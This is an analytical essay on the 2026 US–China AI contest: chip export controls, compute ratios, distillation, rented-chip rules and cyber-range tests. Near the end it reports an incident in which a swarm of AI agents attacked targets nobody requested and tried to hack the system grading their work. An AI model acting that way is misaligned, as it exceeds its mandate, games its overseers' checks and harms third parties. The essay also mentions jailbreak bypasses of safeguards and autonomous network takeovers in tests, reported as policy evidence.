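In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, its flaw-finding model, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. In May the company published *2028*, which took the model as a sign that AI was entering a period of rapid acceleration. The paper urged the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when Anthropic expects Amodei's "country of geniuses" to have arrived. That goal is more specific than Sullivan's 2022 goal of "as large of a lead as possible" in chips. Most estimates from 2026 put the actual US lead at about six or seven months.

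### Two versions of 2028

In the hopeful scenario, Washington stops Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on the outputs of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American laboratory releases a model in 2028 that is as big an advance as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, and defenders use it to fix the security flaws that Chinese hackers rely on.

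In the other version, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the rules. Chinese models stay a few months behind, but Chinese firms and government agencies adopt them faster. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI from data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries.

Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning which countries build the most capable models
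- domestic adoption, meaning which countries put AI to best use in their own economies and governments
- global distribution, meaning whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on
- resilience, meaning which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies

It considers intelligence the most important, but grants that China could make up for weaker models by using them sooner and more widely. Sullivan and Chhabra also worried about this.

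We can learn little from the two versions about how much chips matter, because the United States succeeds at enforcement, adoption and exports in one and does badly at all three in the other. Anthropic doesn't describe a 2028 in which American models are 18 months ahead and China is still better at using AI, though by its own account that could happen.

The argument that more chips produce a lasting lead depends on Anthropic's claim that an advantage in chips compounds into one in algorithms, and does so faster once models do much of the research. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic does not estimate how strong the effect is. The lead depends heavily on whether ten times the chips produce ten times the useful discoveries or only twice as many, and on how soon the other side learns of them.

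### Whether a commanding lead would be decisive

The lead in the hopeful version falls short of a decisive strategic advantage as Bostrom and pimpale define it, and Anthropic says the contest has no finish line. In that version, China keeps building AI and matches each American advance a year or two later. The United States has more influence over Beijing, and its strength discourages aggression, but it can't stop China from developing stronger technology.

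Other parts of the paper point to something stronger. The American lead attracts allies and talented researchers, who extend the lead, while models increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic doesn't explain what would stop this process before the lead became decisive. It also describes 2026 as a likely "breakaway opportunity". If the contest has no finish line, it is not obvious why the next two years should matter so much more than the ten after them. The paper's best answer is that countries that build on American chips and models now may find it expensive to switch, and that the leader can shape norms that others later inherit. Such an advantage could last for decades without letting anyone dominate the world.

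Many of Anthropic's reasons for wanting a lead are more modest still, such as having time for safety tests. It thinks Chinese laboratories take these tests less seriously. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

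The choice of 12 to 24 months is harder to explain. In the pessimistic version, the United States is a few months ahead and has "no security advantages" over China in AI, so Anthropic must think such a lead is worth very little. Yet the company also says a government can field a new military capability in weeks. If so, a lead of a few months should be worth something, unless China's faster adoption offsets it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concluded that in practice they wanted the largest possible lead.

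### Feith's case to the Senate

In June, Feith made a similar argument to the Senate Banking Committee, with more about weapons and enforcement. He said AI was making warfare "personalized", and pointed to Israel's first-night strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in 2025 and to the drones that Ukraine launched from deep inside Russia. He said countries that master this will have enormous advantages. The testimony comes closest to claiming a decisive advantage in a footnote, which quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The Israeli and Ukrainian attacks show that precise targeting can do great damage, but not that either country succeeded because it had a better AI model than its enemy.

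Feith is more useful on how the controls work in practice. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in 2025 without formally replacing it. Chinese firms in China still couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could, until the Commerce Department issued guidance on 31 May 2026. The department was also on course to add fewer names to the Entity List than in any year for a decade. It had briefly tried to extend the list to companies at least half owned by a firm already on it, but shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

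He thought chipmaking equipment might matter more than chips, which give China computing power right away, because the equipment lets China make its own chips later. He also told the committee not to judge the policy by Nvidia's market share in China, because chips sold there could help Chinese firms build AI services that compete with American ones elsewhere.

Feith cited Chinese executives' complaints and smugglers' efforts as evidence that the controls work. Both show that Chinese companies want more chips than they have, but not how far the shortage has set back Chinese models. Determining that requires measuring chips and models separately.

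### Counting chips

Published comparisons of American and Chinese computing power differ by a factor of more than 30, mainly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, forecast for the end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 |
| Share of performance among known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
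| Share of AI computing power delivered since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
| Future access to computing power if controls tighten | | | 11 |
| Computing power of the leading laboratories, 2026 | | | 16 |
| Computing power of new chips in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | | | at least 25 |
| Computing power of new chips in 2026, all American production against Huawei | 6.89 million B300-equivalents | 62,000 to 160,000 | 43 to 111 |

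The smallest ratio comes from Harithas at CSIS, who counted every accelerator equally, however powerful. His total for China is 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Huawei chips, excluding smuggled and rented chips. He also assumed that H20 deliveries would go ahead, but the US government blocked them for three months in 2025.

China's total is much smaller when its chips are roughly converted into H100 equivalents. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's total processing performance, so 1.9 million H20s equal fewer than 300,000 H100s. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performs about 60% as well as an H100. Even if every Huawei chip matched the 910C, and every A800 and H800 counted as a full H100, China's 4.6 million chips would equal only about 2.2 million H100s.

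The shares of world computing power also measure different things. The 75% and 15% come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, and cover only the machines in their dataset. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report where chips have ended up since 2022, so a Malaysian data centre used by Chinese customers counts towards Malaysia. In Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), a Chinese engineer gives the United States 46% and China 21%, but these figures cover computing capacity in general, so they are less informative about AI.

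Huawei's output indicates what China could make for itself, and it is tiny by comparison. The 4% figure that Anthropic cited matches one in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, where McGuire assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, twice his middle estimate. In the middle case, Huawei produces less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia. Anthropic therefore understated its own argument by presenting McGuire's generous case as the forecast. Feith used lower numbers from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls. IFP compared Huawei with all American production, including the chips that Google and Amazon design, and measured both in units of Nvidia's newer B300.

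IFP's 11-to-1 projection covers China's whole AI sector and assumes that Washington tightens the rules. IFP's estimate for the present is higher, at 16 to 1, because it compares only the top laboratories in each country. Neither ratio is an estimate of China's total computing power.

Several people have tried to count that total in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and gets 2.8 million, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Another ChinaTalk writer separately estimated how many chips China's AI workloads would need and got almost the same answer, but warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. IFP's October figure, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports from the South China Morning Post, is 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million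 in 2027. The CSIS number is also 4.6 million, but it counts chips that are less powerful than an H100, so China would need far more than 4.6 million of them to reach IFP's figure.

### Smuggled and rented computing power

China makes or legally buys only part of its AI computing power. IFP estimates, published in Mint, that smuggled chips supply about 22% of it in 2026 and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries supply 24%. Based on IFP's total, each share is roughly a million H100-equivalents.

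Smugglers usually buy servers through a company outside China and then send them to China. In December 2025, according to an indictment that Mint describes, an American export officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. The officer saw dummy servers with stickers peeled off the real ones. Prosecutors say the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is higher, at 660,000, because it allows for undetected smuggling.

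Renting chips requires no deception, because they stay outside China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's computing power but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, because the rented chips sit in larger clusters. It puts that third at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If nearly all of China's rented chips are in clusters that large, China's total computing power would be around six million H100-equivalents, more than twice ChinaTalk's earlier count.

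These routes mattered for the best Chinese models. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips, which no one may sell to China, in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The Commerce Department acted against the rental trade in November, too late to affect most of the models researchers measured in 2026.

### How far behind the models are

The usual way to measure the model gap is to take China's best model and find when an American model first did as well. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines results from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and quotes David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, putting the American lead at "six to nine months".

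The estimated gap is slightly shorter for open-weight models alone. In a UK AI Security Institute study reported by NDTV, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. By late 2026, though, the gap may have been growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months as Chinese laboratories lose access to chips and American models' outputs.

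Raw scores give conflicting impressions of the gap. On one widely used index in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which looks like a very large difference. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that on a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, the leading American model scored 1,503 in March and the leading Chinese model scored 1,464. Under the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American answer only about 56% of the time. People asking everyday questions may not notice the difference that harder tests reveal. A gap measured in months is easier to interpret than either score, but six months of progress in 2026 was worth more than six months in 2023.

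Release dates can also give a misleading picture of the gap. ChinaTalk's December analysis of what would happen if the United States slowed down points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The author would add two months to the gap, which would make it eight or nine months, still well short of Anthropic's goal.

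### From a compute ratio to months

If the leading American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, a lag of six or seven months looks surprisingly short. How short depends on how quickly progress would let a country with less compute reach the same point. A simple formula gives an idea:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

"Effective compute" combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

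If computing power for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and algorithms don't change, the formula again gives a lead of about 21 months for an 11-to-1 advantage. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms' efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Combined with the fourfold growth in computing power, that makes effective compute grow 24-fold a year, which shortens the lead to ln(11) ÷ ln(24) = 0.75 years, or nine months.

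| Compute ratio | Lag if effective compute grows 4-fold a year | 13-fold | 24-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 10 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 11 to 1 | 21 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 16 to 1 | 24 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 25 to 1 | 28 months | 15 months | 12 months |

These numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast. The middle column is based on IFP's conclusion, drawn from how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that a 16-to-1 advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, or roughly 13-fold growth a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests one to two years for a tenfold advantage, which overlaps with the slower columns.

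Judging by the table, a two-year lead would be hard to get from chips alone. With 24-fold growth, the United States would need 24 times China's computing power for a 12-month lead and 576 times (24²) for a 24-month lead. Errors in the count of chips have a fairly small effect on the lag. In the middle column, doubling the estimate of China's computing power shortens it by only about three months.

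Smuggled and rented chips supply about 46% of China's computing power. By the same rough arithmetic, if Chinese laboratories lost that share of their computing power, a ratio of 16 to 1 would become about 30 to 1, and the lag would grow by about three months. The effect on the leading laboratories could be larger, since they depend more on rented chips than the country as a whole does.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. That is a reason to take the faster columns seriously. In May, Anthropic had written that most gains had historically come from using more compute. Both statements can be true if the balance has changed, but *2028* used the older pattern to argue that chips would decide the contest.

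Kaplan also revealed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. At 40% of their maximum speed, 50,000 H100s could do that much work in about two months. The larger Chinese companies could therefore manage the final training run of such a model if they knew exactly what to do. Finding out what to do takes much more compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute went on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, creating training data and other research. Kaplan can therefore play down the size of training runs and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

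It also exposes a hidden assumption in the nine-month figure, which is that Chinese laboratories get every new algorithm as soon as American ones do. Suppose they get each one six months later. The American advantage in effective compute is then 11 times the value of six months of algorithmic progress:

lag = (ln(11) + 0.5 × ln(6)) ÷ ln(24) = 1.04 years

That is about 12 months. If they are as late with algorithms as with everything else, the lag returns to 21 months. Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the case for chip controls only to the extent that algorithms spread. If American laboratories could keep their methods secret, faster algorithmic progress would not shrink their lead.

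### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk's December analysis estimates how much of the American lead China recovers by fast following. It summarises the observed gap as six or seven months and uses IFP's estimate that America's compute advantage should produce a 13-month lead. IFP thinks distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months, based partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. ChinaTalk concludes that without American models to follow, China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

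If distillation accounts for 6.5 months and the remaining gap is about 6.5 months, the two add up to the full 13 months in this estimate, which leaves nothing for the other ways followers save effort. ChinaTalk thinks those matter too. A laboratory that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks much more cheaply, read about methods that others have already tested, or steal secrets. So either distillation contributes less than IFP thinks or, as the author suspects, China would be more than 13 months behind without any help. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites another expert, Saif Khan, who also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but he puts the current gap at three to six months.

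Distillation works because finding a good answer takes more computing power than learning from one. American companies now use over half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that succeed. A lagging competitor can ask the finished model to solve the same problems and train its own model on the answers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers also use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when competitors do it in bulk and without permission, often through fake accounts. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

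In one published experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But nobody has published a comparable test of how much a Chinese model already near the frontier gains from another company's model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, so any estimate of that gain in months involves a good deal of guesswork.

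Some researchers think the usual estimates are too high. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to innovations in Chinese papers that American researchers recognise as real. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that much of what people call distillation is routine work, such as using a model to clean up existing data, and finds mixed evidence of distillation's effect.

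Ideas also take time to spread between companies. Epoch AI argues that a company with little compute would need perhaps three months to train its own version of a new American model, even if it knew how the model worked on the day it came out, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If copying were enough, they could skip most of those experiments.

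Distillation is also a poor way to overtake a competitor. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that distillation would at best let them keep closing the gap, and that it would be hard to surpass Claude by copying it. The ban was also meant to avoid angering the White House.

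American companies have made copying harder by hiding their models' detailed reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says this may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects them to find ways round the new defences. ChinaTalk adds that when a model writes software, the customer still sees the code and the steps the model took, and can test whether the code works. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences are unlikely to be enough while copying remains so attractive.

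The estimate of 13 or 14 months is for a situation China has never been in, since its laboratories have always had American models to learn from. It still matters to the hawks' case. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States. If about half the potential lead is lost through things American companies sell or fail to protect, better security might achieve as much as a large increase in the compute ratio. In the middle column of the table, gaining six months from chips alone would mean raising the ratio from 16 to 1 to nearly 60 to 1.

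### Cyberattacks as a test of whether months matter

A lead of six or seven months could matter a great deal in one field and hardly at all in another. Hacking is a useful example because AI was improving at it very quickly in 2026 and an attack can succeed or fail outright.

The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take control of them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed. This network had proper protections and no planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.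 An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

Models took about eight months to go from first succeeding on the easy network to reliably succeeding on the hard one, only slightly longer than the usual estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models. If China trails by as much in cyber abilities as in general ones, its best models in December could have been near the level of Mythos Preview while America's were breaking into hardened networks at little cost. That lead would be valuable to an intelligence agency. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the latest American models.

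However, a fairly small improvement can take a model from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed in 98%. This makes short leads more valuable in tasks with many steps. It also means a follower could go from useless to dangerous within one or two releases.

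The institute's test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real target might notice an intruder and cut off access. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards too, though a government with its own model could do the same. And because the test compared American models with an older American one, it shows how much difference a few months of progress can make but doesn't measure the gap between the two countries.

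A company network is also very different from a nuclear arsenal. Goldstein and Salib's point that nobody can directly hack the weapons still holds, and a country that lost control of its companies' computers could still retaliate. The result strengthens the case that a short lead gives real power for espionage and sabotage, but it is only weak evidence that this power would be decisive.

The leader also has to use its time well. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by studying patches that had not yet reached users. An American model months ahead of GLM 5.3 could have found those flaws first, but anyone still waiting for the update would have been just as exposed.

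## June to December 2026: Controls on models and rented computing, and the use of a lead to slow down

Until 2026, the AI controls that Washington enforced covered chips and the machines that make them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two American models already on the market, and in November it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. Meanwhile, Amodei began to defend chip controls as a way to give American companies time to slow down.

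### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the bureau cited a possible "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't identify its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans. The Commerce Department later reversed the ban on Fable 5. Anthropic's best models were off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). The administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

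A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers much more easily than a government can recover an exported chip, but it is hard to cut off only the intended users. Anthropic already refused to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies, so most of the law-abiding customers who lost access were in friendly countries or the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. Some are now American citizens, but the order would still have locked many engineers out of models they had helped build.

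Foreign competitors took advantage of the order. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to Washington. A model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day to build, so the order can only have affected the timing and the marketing.

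Their argument about trust is better. A foreign business that has seen American AI become unavailable in an evening has good reason to prefer a model it can download and keep. They note that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But the order was less than three weeks old when they wrote, so it can't have caused much of that rise. The figure also leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

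The bureau said it was worried about hacking, and made no claim in the order about lasting dominance. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the policy, accept that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could help a hostile user if its safeguards failed. The episode mostly shows that the government had no suitable tool. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that the government used legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to replace those powers.

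### The rule on rented chips

As the rules on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to unclear wording in an October 2023 rule. The rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not specify whether that covered a data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Many companies assumed that it did not.

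On 16 November 2026 the bureau released an interim final rule on the subject, the kind that takes effect while the public can still comment on it. The bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. That is a change for the Treasury, which led the opposition to chip controls under Biden. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes the announcement's wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

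The Vanguard USA (2026) sets out the main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes.
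- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever will use them, unless they are going to an American company that meets reporting requirements.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future chips.
- The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

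The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The new rule takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it, which was due to happen on 19 November. Existing operators then get a 90-day grace period, which would end on 17 February 2027. Some early reports mistook the end of that period for the date the rule takes effect.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759), which is very few for training a frontier model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 50,000 H100s about two months and 750 of them nearly 11 years. But 750 chips are enough to run trained models for a fair number of customers, so the limit still allows ordinary business.

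### One data centre under the rule

A Malaysian company might have two linked data centres, one with 500 H100s and the other with 400, and rent all 900 chips to the Singapore subsidiary of an AI company in Beijing.

The customer's address is in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is in China, so the limit applies. Separately, the two sites would provide 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, both under the limit. Because they share work, the rule adds them together, for a total of 14.2 million. The operator must therefore get a licence within the 90 days or take back 141 of the chips, leaving the customer with 759 and a total just under 12 million.

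If the operator wants to buy more chips, its supplier needs a licence simply because the data centres are in Malaysia. The supplier also has to ask who the operator's customers are and who owns them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the operator won't answer, the government presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use.

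| Change to the case | Does the 12-million limit require a licence? |
|---|---|
| The two sites are separate and share no work | Apparently not, since each is below the limit |
| The customer is an American start-up that trains models for the Beijing company | Yes |
| The chips only choose products for the customer's online shoppers | No |
| The data centres are in Germany | Yes, though Germany is not one of the five listed countries |
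| An American company owns the data centres | Yes, though it can avoid the separate licence for Malaysia |
| A Malaysian bank rents the chips at first, and the Beijing company takes over the lease later | Yes, from the change of customer |

The last line extends the controls to chips that have already left the United States. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that a data centre may need American permission to change how it uses chips it already has.

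The first and third lines are possible loopholes. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and run copies of a finished model on them. This would not help it much with training, which needs thousands of chips working together. Replacing the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can rent for frontier training would take about 1,600 data centres just under the limit. The exemption for recommender systems may be harder to police. The same chips can be used to recommend videos or train a language model, so an operator has to know what its customer is doing with them as well as who owns that customer.

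### Whether anyone can enforce it

If the rule cut off every rented chip, Chinese laboratories would lose about a third of the computing power they can use for their most advanced models. The American advantage would rise from 16:1 to about 24:1. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, this increase would add roughly two months to China's lag (ln(1.5) ÷ ln(13) = 0.16 years).

The controls depend heavily on whether suppliers can find out who uses their chips. On 3 December Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said the culprit was somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia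 had knowingly diverted any chips.

Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after some attempts to inspect its shipments were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating. The day before Huang testified, Nvidia's general counsel had testified in private to two House committees. In KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Brian Mast, who chairs one of them, says that Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that makes video game chips.

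If Huang is right that Nvidia can't see that far down its supply chain, a rule that relies on what suppliers know will miss a lot. The new duty to collect ownership records should help with honest data centres, but others can lie. Huawei's shell company ordered directly from TSMC, and TSMC still made the chips. But renting is in some ways harder to hide than smuggling, because a rented cluster stays in a building that inspectors can visit, uses a lot of electricity and has to send its results to the customer. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

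Huang promised a new compliance chief, a board committee on export controls and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that he had claimed Nvidia tracked every chip.

Congress was considering four bills that would go further, none of which had become law by early December.

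- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. It has support in both parties.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales. It also has bipartisan support, and is the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in January.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment.
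- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing.

TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists the first three as Amodei's requests in connection with the annual defence bill. Any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them after Democrats take control of both houses. A further proposal, Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, would give American companies first refusal on advanced chips that suppliers want to sell to countries under arms embargoes (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

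The Remote Access Security Act matters because the November rule may be open to legal challenge. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. WilmerHale notes that the department had also supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such services. The department now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A data centre operator that relied on the earlier advice has a reasonable complaint and possibly a good case in court.

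### Who bears the cost

The burden falls most obviously on the five listed countries. Their companies need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can receive by filing monthly reports. The department has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Supporters can reply that these countries acquired so many chips partly by serving Chinese customers, and that the rule is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule would have been. Katten stresses that the rule does not ban American chips from allied data centres. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers still faces delays and paperwork because of a problem it did not cause.

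The older objection is that every new restriction pushes China to make its own chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser think earlier controls led China to build cheap, open technology that no longer depends on the United States. They take Beijing's refusal to let its laboratories import many H200s as the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI, because a country in such a sprint would accept the better chip.

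Renting weakens the evidence that China prefers self-sufficiency to speed. While customs officials kept H200s out of China, Chinese companies could still rent better American chips in Malaysia, so the refusal hurt them less than it seemed to. If the November rule works, Beijing will face a harder choice. Letting in the chips that have been sitting in Hong Kong would suggest that the shortage is hurting Chinese companies, while continuing to refuse them would be much stronger evidence that Beijing puts self-sufficiency ahead of speed.

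Losing access to rented chips will certainly make Chinese companies want more of Huawei's. But they already want more computing power than they can get, and more orders help Huawei only if its factories can produce more chips, which depends heavily on chipmaking equipment. Tighter limits on renting are therefore more likely to speed up Chinese chipmaking if allies keep selling China that equipment.

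### A lead to spend on safety

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the whole internet.

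His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and governments would try to reach agreements with China and other authoritarian countries. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

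The plan lets American companies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that if they slowed down more than this, Chinese projects would take the lead, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and be able to "militarily dominate democracies". Because a larger lead would allow a longer delay, Amodei wanted Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, remote access and unauthorised distillation.

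Amodei and Aschenbrenner had already wanted a lead partly for safety, but Amodei's entente strategy was also meant to use it to win lasting military superiority. If American companies use up their lead by slowing down for safety, the United States can no longer use it against a rival. Someone who wants to win should therefore want American laboratories to continue at full speed after chip controls have slowed China.

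A simple budget shows how much caution a lead can pay for:

remaining lead = *L* − (1 − *f*) × *T*

Here *L* is the lead in months, *T* is the length of the slowdown in months, and *f* is the speed of American progress as a fraction of what it would otherwise be. The formula assumes that China continues at its old speed and that the lead would otherwise stay the same. If American companies work at half speed for a year, they use up six months of their lead. A lead of six and a half months would shrink to two weeks, and a lead of 18 months would shrink to a year.

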